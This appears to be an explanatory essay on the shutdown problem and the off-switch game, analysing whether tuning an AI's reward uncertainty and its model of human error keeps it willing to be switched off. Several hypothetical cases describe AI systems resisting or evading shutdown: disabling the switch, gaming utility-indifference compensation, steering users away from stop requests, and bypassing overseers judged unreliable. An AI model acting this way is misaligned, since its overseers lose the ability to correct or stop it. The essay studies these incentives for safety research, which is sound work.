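# Reward uncertainty and the off switch: whether a prior can be tuned so that an AI keeps itself open to shutdown

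## The shutdown problem and the proposal to solve it with uncertainty

The shutdown problem is the problem of building an artificial agent that does useful work and lets people switch it off when they want to. It arises when an agent can plan around its supervisors, because such an agent could disable its own switch, copy itself to another computer, or talk its operators out of pressing the button.

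*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines in check by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The paper argues that a capable machine would have a reason to leave the power switch alone if it were unsure what people want and took an attempt to switch it off as evidence of what they want. The strength of that reason depends on how unsure the machine is and how reliable it takes people to be. A designer can set both assumptions, at least in principle, which raises the question of whether some setting of them solves the problem.

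### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to resist

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems of any design, whatever their goals, will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once somebody turns it off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets people do so, and it will act to prevent them from turning it off.

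Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, worth 1 if the cup arrives and 0 if it does not, and the robot puts the chance of someone switching it off on the way at 10 per cent. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch working and 1 if it disables it. A robot that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch unless doing so carries a penalty of more than 0.1, even though its goal gives no value to survival itself. Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, made this point in his 2019 book with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which is quoted in *The shutdown problem*, a paper on shutdown as an engineering puzzle.

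The coffee robot can have a reason to resist shutdown even if it is indifferent between life and death. This answers the common reply that a machine will not resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to value its own life. Finding out that its makers intended some other goal does not help either, because the robot ranks its options by the goal it has, and a correction would lower the score on that goal.

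Philosophers disagree about how far the argument applies. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reports Gallow's analysis of what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. Gallow found some bias towards preserving those desires and keeping options open, but none towards the agent's own survival. Clark replies that this result does not matter for a goal that takes time to achieve, since an early shutdown necessarily lowers the agent's chances of achieving it. But Clark concedes that this establishes only the direction of the incentive, not its size. That seems right, because if the coffee robot put the chance of someone pressing the off switch at one in ten thousand, even a trivial drawback to tampering with the switch would outweigh the gain.

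### Corrigibility, and the limits of indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the word "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates with correction despite incentives of this kind. They set four minimum conditions:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
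3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

An agent that shut itself down immediately would cause no trouble but do no work, so the formal version of the problem in the same paper also requires the agent not to cause its own shutdown and to otherwise do its job. It is hard to meet all the requirements at once.

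Soares and colleagues studied the shutdown problem in a model where an agent acts, the programmers either press a button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The designer has one scoring rule for the agent's ordinary work and another that rewards it for stopping after a press, and must combine them. The agent gains by preventing the press if the reward for stopping is too small, and by provoking a press if the reward is too large, perhaps by deliberately doing harm so that the programmers press the button.

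The obvious fix is to make the agent expect the same score whether or not the button is pressed. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, devised a technique called utility indifference that does this by giving the agent a compensating reward after a press. Such an agent will give up nothing to prevent a press, but it will also give up nothing to keep the button useful. For example, if it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop on command.

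The agent may also exploit the compensation. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin gives an expected score of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its own button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when the agent scores 10, and the compensation raises the value of the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10, and builds it.

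Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that these attempts leave the robot, at best, indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. An indifferent robot will disable the switch if doing so brings any small side benefit. In his lecture slides *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell attributes the problem to the fixed reward function. The human needs a switch because she does not know at design time whether she will later want the robot off. But a reward function that scores states of the world commits the robot to a preference about the switch, which makes the robot either useless or dangerous, depending on which preference it has.

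### Assistance games

An assistance game avoids that commitment. It has two players, a human and a robot, who both try to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what her utility is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalised the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The parameters of a reward function are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees the parameters, and both players receive the same reward at every step. The paper's title, usually shortened to CIRL, is also a name for these games. The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* notes that researchers have recently preferred the term "assistance games", while Hadfield-Menell, in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, describes CIRL as the simplest base case of the wider class.

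The robot in such a game always aims to do well by the human, but it has to learn what that involves. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to have a cup ready for her, rather than learn to want coffee for itself. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates two principles behind the approach: the robot starts out uncertain about human preferences, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

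Four terms recur in this work. Utility, or reward, is a number for how good an outcome is for the human. A hot coffee at eight might count as 5, and a cup spilled on her papers as −20. The robot's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before seeing any evidence, such as a 70 per cent chance that a new owner drinks coffee. Its posterior is the updated set of probabilities after it sees evidence, perhaps 20 per cent once she has pushed the cup away two mornings running. Its human model is its assumption about how her behaviour depends on what she wants, for example that she pushes a cup away because she dislikes coffee and not because she is half asleep.

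An example from the CIRL paper combines the four. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human's utility is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. She goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If the robot's prior treats every value of θ as equally likely, the average is 0.5, and making 90 of one item has an expected utility of 45. Making 50 of each is worth exactly 50 whatever θ is, so without further evidence the robot should make both. The human then makes two paperclips. If the robot models her as making whichever item she prefers, it infers that θ is above 0.5. Its posterior average rises to 0.75, 90 paperclips have an expected utility of 67.5, and it switches to making only paperclips. If the robot instead models her as picking at random, the same two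 paperclips carry no information, so its posterior equals its prior and it keeps making 50 of each.

Human models are also the hardest of the four to get right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that building accurate models of humans is still an open problem after decades of research in cognitive science, neuroscience and behavioural economics.

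### The proposal

The off-switch game applies this framework to a single decision. The robot is considering an action but does not know its utility for the human, U. It can bypass the human by acting without giving her a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0 in the model. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action, leaving the switch working and abiding by her answer.

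Whether the robot has reason to leave the switch working depends on what it takes a press to mean. If lightning might cut the power, a strike gives the robot no information about U, so it has good reason to fit a lightning rod. But if a person presses the switch because the action would be bad for her, the press is evidence that U is below 0, and a robot that works for her benefit would rather be off than go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this gives the robot a positive incentive to leave the switch working, as long as the human is not too irrational.

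The robot's reason to defer therefore depends on two quantities. The first is reward uncertainty, the spread of the robot's beliefs about U, written σ when those beliefs form a bell curve with mean μ. The second is the noise level β, which measures how irrational the robot takes the human to be, from 0 for a perfect chooser to infinity for a random one. According to Hadfield-Menell's slides, the more error-prone the human is, the more uncertain the robot has to be to stay corrigible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any distribution of beliefs and any kind of irrationality.

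The proposal is to describe reward uncertainty and human irrationality with parameters, and to choose values at which the robot does not disable its off switch. Both parameters describe the robot's beliefs, which can be wrong. To make the robot defer, a designer could make it more uncertain than the evidence warrants or have it treat people as more reliable than they are. Whether this works is a separate question from whether deference is worth giving the robot inaccurate beliefs.

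Soares and colleagues doubted the idea before anyone had formalised the game. They imagined programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, leave it uncertain about what satisfies people, and trust that they can voice their displeasure if it misbehaves. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about how to satisfy people, not about whether the programmers were right to make satisfaction the target. The example is crude, as they admit, but it shows that even a lot of uncertainty is not enough if it is about the wrong thing.

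*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more basic reservation, which is that the result assumes an agent already trying to optimise a human's utility, and nobody knows how to build one reliably. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the games are primarily an analytical tool, and that building present-day systems as solutions to them would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe.

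### Keeping the channel open, listening and obeying

The phrase "allows shutdown" covers several behaviours, and an agent can show one without the others. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a future chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people in conversation. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, which would interfere with the channel through which a command would come. It might also receive the request and disobey it by opening a new chat window to carry on. Carey and Everitt therefore model the human's request, the agent's decision to comply and the shutdown itself as separate events.

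Listening to a command here means treating it as evidence about what the human wants, a step between receiving the command and obeying it. A household robot told to stop vacuuming may correctly infer that the noise bothers its owner. If it then starts polishing the silver, it has kept the channel open and listened to the command without shutting down.

The original off-switch game leaves out this possibility by making the human's press final once the robot has deferred. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes the rules so that the robot must itself choose to comply. The post also describes the reverse case, an assistant that picks up a mug without asking but would shut off at once if told to. That assistant has bypassed its owner by the standard of the off-switch game, though few owners would mind. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, goes further by giving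 an agent separate goals for deferring to people and for preserving their access to the switch.

The distinction matters for the tuning proposal because uncertainty does not support the three behaviours equally. A robot that lacks information has a direct reason to keep open the channel that supplies it, and to listen. It has a reason to obey only if, after taking the command into account, it concludes that stopping is best for the human. Anyone who proposes a setting of σ and β as a solution should therefore state which of the three behaviours it secures and over what range of values, how much useful work the robot gives up, and which errors or changes in circumstances would give the robot a reason to bypass the human.

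## A human who never presses the switch by mistake

The simplest human to model is one who stops the robot exactly when its action would be bad for her. The noise level β is then 0, and almost any uncertainty about U gives the robot a reason to defer to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this as their first theorem about the off-switch game, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### The rules and the payoffs

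The robot moves first and chooses whether to bypass the human, switch itself off or defer to her. If it defers, she has two options. She can let the action go ahead, in which case the robot does what it proposed, or she can switch the robot off. Both players receive the human's utility:

| Robot's move | Human would let the action go ahead | Human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | U | U |
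| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human chooses according to U, but the robot has only a prior over U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she cannot write down her utility function and give it to the robot, so the robot is still uncertain about U when the game begins. Some of this uncertainty may be about facts rather than her preferences. A robot that knew exactly what she liked could still propose something she knows to be disastrous, because it lacks information that she has.

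The model leaves out a great deal. The robot faces no penalty for disabling the switch, there is one human and one decision, and her reply is the only evidence about U the robot can get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, another simple model used to represent many more complicated situations.

To calculate the incentive to defer, let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its utility is U. Deferring then has an expected utility of E[π(U) × U], where E stands for the average over the robot's prior. Bypassing has an expected utility of E[U], and switching off is worth 0. The incentive to defer is the gap between deferring and the better of the other two:

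Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

If Δ is positive, the robot defers. If Δ is negative, it bypasses the human when E[U] is above 0 and switches itself off when E[U] is below 0. If Δ is 0, deferring is as good as the best alternative.

### Theorem 1

The theorem's rational human lets the action go ahead whenever U is 0 or more and stops it whenever U is negative. To work out what the robot should do, we can split its prior into cases where the action is good and cases where it is bad. The expected gain G is the probability that the action is good times its average utility in those cases. The expected loss L is the probability that it is bad times the average harm in those cases.

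1. Bypassing the human takes the good cases together with the bad ones, so it is worth G − L.
2. Switching itself off is worth 0.
3. Deferring is worth G, because the human lets the good cases through and stops the bad ones.

Deferring therefore beats bypassing by L and beats switching off by G. Since Δ compares deferring with the better of those two options, it equals the smaller of G and L. Neither can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the other options. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, then G and L are both positive and deferring is strictly best.

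Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through a numerical example from Russell's 2019 book. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Rob thinks that the utility of the booking could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so if Rob had to choose between booking and doing nothing, it would book. If it asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40 per cent chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright. In the terms above, G is 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so Δ is 8.

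The proof does not depend on the shape of the prior. When the robot defers, the human gets U if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, which is the best available result in either case, whatever the robot believed beforehand. If the human never makes mistakes and the prior leaves some probability on each side of zero, a designer could therefore make the robot much too uncertain, or get the average of U badly wrong, without making the outcome of this game worse.

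The theorem guarantees that Δ is positive, but Δ can be very small. If the robot's beliefs form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Δ is about 0.4σ when μ is 0, about 0.08σ when μ is one standard deviation above zero, below 0.01σ at two, and about 0.0004σ at three. The figures are the same for means below zero, where the robot is comparing deferring with switching itself off. So a robot that is nearly sure of its plan still prefers to ask, but by so little that a slight drawback to asking, or a slight doubt about the human's judgement, could reverse the preference.

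To count as "rational" here, the human also has to know whether U is above or below zero for whatever the robot proposes. Alice could have perfectly consistent preferences and still not qualify, for instance if she approves the booking without knowing that there is a building site next door.

### Why a random switch gives no reason to defer

Suppose a random event, such as lightning, decides whether the robot stays on, so that the action goes ahead with a fixed probability p, independent of U. Leaving the switch working is then worth p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0.

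In the hotel example, we can replace Alice with a device that approves 60 per cent of proposals at random. It approves as often as she would, but waiting for its response is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 10 for booking at once. Δ drops from 8 to −4, although Rob's uncertainty about the hotel has not changed. Alice's approvals were valuable because she gave them when the booking was good.

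Reward uncertainty alone therefore does not make the robot more open to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connect this with a known fact about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. If an agent is unsure of its reward function and cannot learn more about it, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that the reward equalled the average of its beliefs. Increasing σ changes what the robot does only if the robot can observe something that depends on U.

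With a random switch, the robot can at best reach a tie. This happens if E[U] is 0, if E[U] is positive and the action is sure to go ahead (p = 1), or if E[U] is negative and the action is sure to be stopped (p = 0). The tie leaves the robot indifferent, much as Armstrong's compensating rewards did.

### A robot that is already certain

Corollary 1 in the same paper covers the opposite case, in which a person holds the switch but the robot has no uncertainty. If the robot is sure that U is 10, bypassing the human is worth 10, and deferring is worth 10 times the probability that she lets the action go ahead. Any chance that she presses the switch by mistake therefore makes deferring worse than bypassing her. If the robot is sure that U is −10, switching itself off is worth 0, and deferring is worth −10 times that probability, so any chance that she approves the action by mistake makes deferring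 worse than switching off.

If the robot is certain that U has some value u, then Δ is −(1 − π(u)) × u when u is positive and π(u) × u when u is negative. (The formula printed in the paper swaps these two cases, but the conclusion is correct.) Both expressions are 0 if the human is sure to choose correctly and negative otherwise, so a robot that is certain of U will defer only to a human who makes no mistakes.

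Even when the human never presses the switch by mistake, a robot that is certain of U has no positive reason to defer to her. It already knows what she will answer, so deferring does no better than doing the right thing without asking. The robot can gain from her reply only if it is uncertain about U and her reply depends on U.

### Good's theorem on free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning behind Theorem 1 "exactly analogous" to a result the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

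The hotel example shows how the proof works. If Rob decides without hearing from Alice, it has to pick one act for both of her possible answers. Booking is worth 30 if she would have approved and −20 if she would have refused, which averages 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10. If Rob hears the answer first, it can pick the better act for each, which gives 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. It could still choose the same act after either answer, so hearing the answer cannot lower the expected result. The theorem concerns only what an agent should expect in advance, so evidence may still mislead the agent on a particular occasion.

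Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, and Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, set out the conditions that the proof needs:

- Looking is free, which means that it leaves the options, the utilities and the relevant facts as they were. Rob's question would break this condition if being asked changed what Alice wanted.
- The agent maximises expected utility and has a precise probability for every event.
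- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, meaning that its new probabilities will equal its old ones conditional on what it has learned, and that it will act on the result.
- The possible observations exclude one another, and the agent learns exactly which of them is true.

Ahmed and Salow show that the last condition can fail. They imagine a clock with one hand, sixty positions and no markings. A glance tells you where the hand is to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, you can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54, and since two of these are even, you conclude that the hand is probably at an even position. If it is at an even position, you conclude that it is probably at an odd one. If somebody offers you bets on "odd" and "even" at 60 cents each, paying a dollar if they win, you will buy the losing bet every time you look. A plain yes or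 no that the robot hears correctly does satisfy the condition, so the clock example doesn't undermine the off-switch game as it stands.

### Agents that would rather not know

Neth's first objection to the off-switch result is that some agents can rationally refuse free information. Neth argues that if Rob has no wish to learn what Alice wants, it has no reason to defer to her. Neth's examples are agents that give special weight to the worst case, agents with imprecise probabilities, and agents that doubt their own ability to update. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists two of these, risk aversion and imprecise probabilities, among the four major challenges to expected utility theory.

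Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is the best-developed account of an agent that worries about the worst case. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* that the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement. It weights each improvement by some function of the probability p of getting at least that much, such as p², rather than by p itself. With p², a 50 per cent chance of doing better counts for only 25 per cent.

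Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, shows how such an agent comes to avoid evidence. It must choose between two lotteries:

| | Case A (probability 1/6) | Case B (probability 1/3) | Case C (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

With the weighting p², Lottery 1 is worth about 0.28 and Lottery 2 about 0.14, so the agent prefers Lottery 1. It can find out without penalty whether case C holds. If it learns that C does not hold, the values change to about 1.11 and 1.22, and it switches to Lottery 2. If C does hold, both lotteries pay nothing. Looking therefore has the same result as choosing Lottery 2, which the agent considers worse before looking, so it prefers not to look.

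This problem cannot arise for Rob while Alice is a perfect judge. In Ye's example, the evidence rules out case C but leaves the agent exposed to a loss in case A. Alice's answer leaves no such risk, because she approves the booking only if it is good for her and refuses it only if it is bad. With the weighting p², booking the hotel without asking is worth about −6.7 to Rob, and asking first is worth 7.2. A cautious Rob would no longer book without asking, but it still has a clear reason to ask.

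Similar reasoning covers agents with imprecise probabilities, who assign an event a range of probabilities, such as 20 to 60 per cent that Alice likes the hotel. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not extend to such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose. But Theorem 1 holds for every prior that gives some weight to both good and bad outcomes. If all the priors in Rob's range do so, deferring is the best option under each of them, and Rob does not have to settle on one.

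Doubt about updating is more serious. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives the example of Ann, who can watch one toss of a coin of unknown bias before betting on the next. She thinks the second toss will match the first with probability 2/3. A modest bet on a match, which wins or loses a dollar, is then worth a third of a dollar on average. A reckless bet, which wins two dollars or loses ten, is worth minus two dollars. Ann knows that she may read too much into the first toss and take the reckless bet. If she puts the chance of this above 1/7, she expects to do better by not watching, even if she would never actually make the mistake.

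Neth also proves that if an agent has any doubt of this sort, however small, there is some possible choice in which it would prefer to decline free information, provided that its lapses are unrelated to which act is really best. A machine is likely to have such doubt, because exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general. A real system will at best approximate it, and a capable one would presumably know this about itself.

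Whether this affects the off-switch game depends on whether the robot makes another choice after the human replies. Under the original rules, the human's reply takes effect automatically, so it doesn't matter how well the robot would have interpreted the reply, updated on it or chosen again. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that the objection depends on how one reads this part of the game.

Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle than Good's. They argue that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up, even if it never learns the answer. For example, you could program a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of, without ever finding out. Their argument requires only that the agent can rank its options consistently, which most rivals to expected utility theory allow. The principle applies to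 deferring to a perfect human, because deferring makes the action depend on whether U is negative.

If the robot must itself decide whether to comply, its self-doubt does affect whether it defers to the human. Mishandling a correct answer has the same effect as receiving a wrong one, so even with a perfect human, the robot is in the same position as one whose human sometimes errs. How much doubt it takes to make the robot bypass the human depends on Δ. A small doubt is enough if the robot was already nearly sure of its plan, because it had little to gain from asking.

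The objection also applies to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' broader suggestion that their analysis points towards systems that "seek out" human oversight. Seeking out oversight presumably means more than submitting one plan for a yes or no. If Rob were choosing between several itineraries and Alice could give it useful but incomplete information, it could prefer not to ask, like the agent in Ye's example.

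One response is to build only machines that maximise expected utility. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want machines that act for them to share that sensitivity. Philosophers have not settled whether such preferences are rational. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends them against critics who argue that only expected utility maximisers are rational. Ye offers a way round the dispute. An agent that is certain to follow whichever plan it judged best beforehand never prefers to avoid more evidence, even if its preferences change after it sees the evidence. The automatic switch commits the robot in this way for a single yes or no. For anything more complicated, a designer would have to build the commitment into the robot.

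## A human who errs less when more is at stake

People sometimes stop actions they should have allowed, or the reverse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a "noisily rational" human, who usually makes the better choice and errs mostly when little is at stake. With such a human, the robot no longer has a guaranteed reason to defer. Whether it defers depends on how σ compares with β.

### The noisily rational human

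If the robot proposes an action with utility U, this human lets it go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

When U is 0, the human is equally likely to approve the action or press the switch. She approves 73 per cent of actions with a utility of β, 88 per cent of those with 2β, 95 per cent with 3β and over 99 per cent with 5β. She presses the switch at the same rates for harmful actions of the same size. Each additional β of benefit or harm multiplies her odds of choosing correctly by about 2.7.

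β is measured in the same units as utility, so it marks the size of stake at which she starts to become reliable. (Some authors use the inverse. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, restates the results below with a β that is high for a reliable human.)

In the hotel example, Rob can tolerate a lot of noise in Alice's decisions because it knows so little about the hotel. With a perfect Alice, Rob's incentive to defer, Δ, was 8. If Alice is noisily rational, Δ drops to about 6.5 at β = 10 and 3.7 at β = 20, and it turns negative once β passes about 43. At that point, Alice would turn down even the best possible booking, worth 60, one time in five.

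### Theorem 2

The second theorem in the 2017 paper assumes that the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It splits the incentive to defer into a benefit and a cost:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C stands for a correction, which happens when the human overrides what the robot would otherwise have done. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so the human corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so the human corrects it by approving the action. The term |μ| × Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were just as frequent but happened at random.

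The benefit term exists because the human is more likely to correct worse actions. π′(U) is the slope of her policy, or how fast her probability of approving rises as the action gets better. E[π′(U)] is the average of that slope over the robot's beliefs. For the noisily rational human, the slope is π(U) × (1 − π(U)) / β. It is steepest at U = 0, where it equals 1/(4β), and almost flat for actions that are clearly good or clearly bad. The average slope is therefore small if she is very noisy or if the robot can already predict her answer.

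The proof uses a property of bell curves. If X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for any smooth function f,

E[X × f(X)] = μ × E[f(X)] + σ² × E[f′(X)]

1. Put U for X and π for f. Deferring is then worth μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)].
2. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to bypass the human, which is worth μ. Subtracting it leaves σ² × E[π′(U)] − μ × (1 − E[π(U)]), and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability of a press.
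3. If μ is negative, the best alternative is switching off, which is worth 0. Nothing needs subtracting, and E[π(U)] is the probability of an approval.

(The proof sketch in the paper assigns the last two cases the wrong way round, but the theorem is right.)

Two results hold for any human whose policy has a slope, not just the noisily rational one. If μ is 0, the cost term vanishes and the robot defers however small σ is, provided that the human is on average more likely to approve better actions. If the average slope is negative, meaning that she tends to press the off switch more as the action gets better, Δ is negative for every σ. The robot then won't defer to her however uncertain it is, because it believes she is working against her own interests.

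A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), reaches similar conclusions from a different account of human error, in which random noise distorts the human's utilities. It proves that uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deference to such a human.

### One proposal, three settings

Suppose the robot expects its action to be worth 1. Numerical integration gives these values for three combinations of σ and β:

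| σ | β | Benefit term | Cost term | Δ | Robot's estimate of U after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 | +0.08 | −0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.13 | +0.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.35 | +0.21 | −0.60 |

In the first row, the human never errs and the robot defers. In the second, she is noisy, and the chance that she presses the switch nearly doubles, from 16 to 30 per cent. About two in three of those presses are mistakes. Most of the mistakes do little harm, because she makes them when U is close to 0, but together they lose more utility than the correct presses save, so the robot bypasses her. In the third row, she is just as noisy. The average slope is a little lower than before (0.14 instead of 0.18), but doubling σ quadruples the factor that multiplies it, so the robot defers again.

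So either parameter can reverse the decision while the other stays fixed, and the robot's best guess about the action is the same throughout.

The last column shows why the results reverse. In the second row, a press lowers the robot's estimate of U from 1 to 0.41. The press is evidence against the robot's plan, but not enough for the robot to drop it, so the robot gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision. In the other two rows, a press brings the estimate below zero. In general, when μ is positive, Δ equals the probability of a press times the expected harm of acting in spite of it, so the robot leaves its switch working exactly when it would expect acting after a press to do harm.

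That makes keeping the channel open the same as obeying in this game, but only because the robot decides about the switch before it sees the human's answer and cannot learn from anyone else.

### Where the robot defers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ with σ on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical, in separate plots for negative, zero and positive μ. In all three, Δ is highest at the bottom right, where the robot is unsure and the human is reliable, and lowest at the top left, where the robot is sure and the human is unreliable. When μ is 0, the robot has no reason to prefer any other option to deferring. The plots for negative and positive μ each have a boundary where Δ is 0.

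They draw this boundary without giving a formula for it, but a simple one exists. Take a positive μ and compare a gain of some size u with a harm of the same size:

1. Before the human answers, the odds that the action is worth +u rather than −u are exp(2μu/σ²).
2. She is less likely to press if the action is good, and a press multiplies those odds by exp(−u/β).
3. After a press, the odds are therefore exp(u × (2μ/σ² − 1/β)).

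If 2μ/σ² is smaller than 1/β, a press makes every possible harm likelier than the gain of the same size, so the robot's estimate falls below zero. If it is larger, every gain remains likelier than the matching harm and the estimate stays positive. The same reasoning works in mirror image for a negative μ. The robot defers, then, if and only if

σ² > 2β|μ|

This agrees with the table. When μ and β are both 1, the robot needs a σ above about 1.41, so a σ of 1 is too low and a σ of 2 is high enough.

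A negative Δ threatens human control over shutdown only if μ is positive, because the robot then acts without asking the human. If μ is negative, it switches itself off without asking, since she might approve a harmful action by mistake. With μ = −1, σ = 1 and β = 1, deferring has an expected utility of −0.13, and switching off has 0. The robot may give up a good plan this way, which makes it less useful but no harder to stop.

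### The toddler in the driverless car

The robot should sometimes be on the wrong side of that boundary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely. The toddler might press a big red off switch for any reason or none, and would hardly understand a fault in the car's driving, so offering the switch would be irresponsible. This case lies in the top left corner of the plot for a positive μ.

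Their argument concerns the passenger's limited reasoning, so it can extend to a competent adult who is not paying attention, but not to an adult with a physical disability. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a driver who has been doing something else has a high "effective beta" while switching back to driving, and may do worse in those seconds than the car's best guess.

We can use the formula for the boundary to work out how uncertain the car would have to be before it let the toddler decide. Suppose the trip is worth 10 and the toddler's β is also 10. The car would defer only if σ were above about 14, and it would then assign a probability of nearly one in four to the trip to preschool doing more harm than good. A designer could program in such a belief, but the toddler would still cancel about 27 per cent of perfectly good trips.

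A robot that is sure of its plan and thinks the people around it are as unreliable as toddlers will bypass them under the same test, even if the plan is bad and the people are reliable. Filan raised this worry in the interview, saying that deference the robot calculates case by case might be brittle if the robot is wrong about what people want or how their actions relate to what they want.

### Whether higher stakes make people more careful

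The model of a noisily rational human is reassuring about important decisions. Multiplying every utility by ten raises both μ and σ from 1 to 10. If β stays at 1, Δ rises from −0.13 to about +0.8, even though the ratio of σ to μ is unchanged. The human has become reliable because hardly any of the utilities are now close to zero. If this model is correct, a robot that ignores people on minor decisions could still defer to them on any serious one.

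The evidence suggests that raising the stakes does little to reduce people's errors. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that bring out four well-known errors: neglecting base rates, anchoring on an irrelevant number, failing to think through contingencies, and trusting a wrong intuition. Some students could earn nothing for correct answers, some an ordinary laboratory payment, and some a very large sum. When the stakes were very high, students took 40 per cent longer to answer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

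An experiment with reasoning problems does not settle how people use off switches. The model may well describe how people react to high-stakes dangers they can easily recognise, such as a car heading for a wall. It is less convincing for a proposal whose harm becomes apparent only after careful thought, since extra effort did little to help the students on problems that required such thought. The Stanford AI Lab, in a post about how robots predict people, also describes the noisily rational model as suited to decisions whose outcomes are certain, whereas somebody deciding whether to stop a robot often has to guess at the outcome.

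If the chance of a mistake stays the same however much is at stake, scaling up all the utilities no longer makes the robot more likely to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* points out that Theorem 2 also assumes a bell curve, which gives very little probability to extreme outcomes.

### What exaggerated uncertainty costs

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) lists the tuning proposal among the known approaches to corrigibility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already examined half of that proposal, exaggerated uncertainty, in their original paper.

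They imagine a designer building a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how the utility of the action varies across customers, and she expects the customer to give the robot a noisy estimate of the customer's own utility. The robot should combine the market research with this estimate by the ordinary rules of probability. But the designer could tell the robot that the customer's estimates are much noisier than they are, leaving it more uncertain than the evidence warrants.

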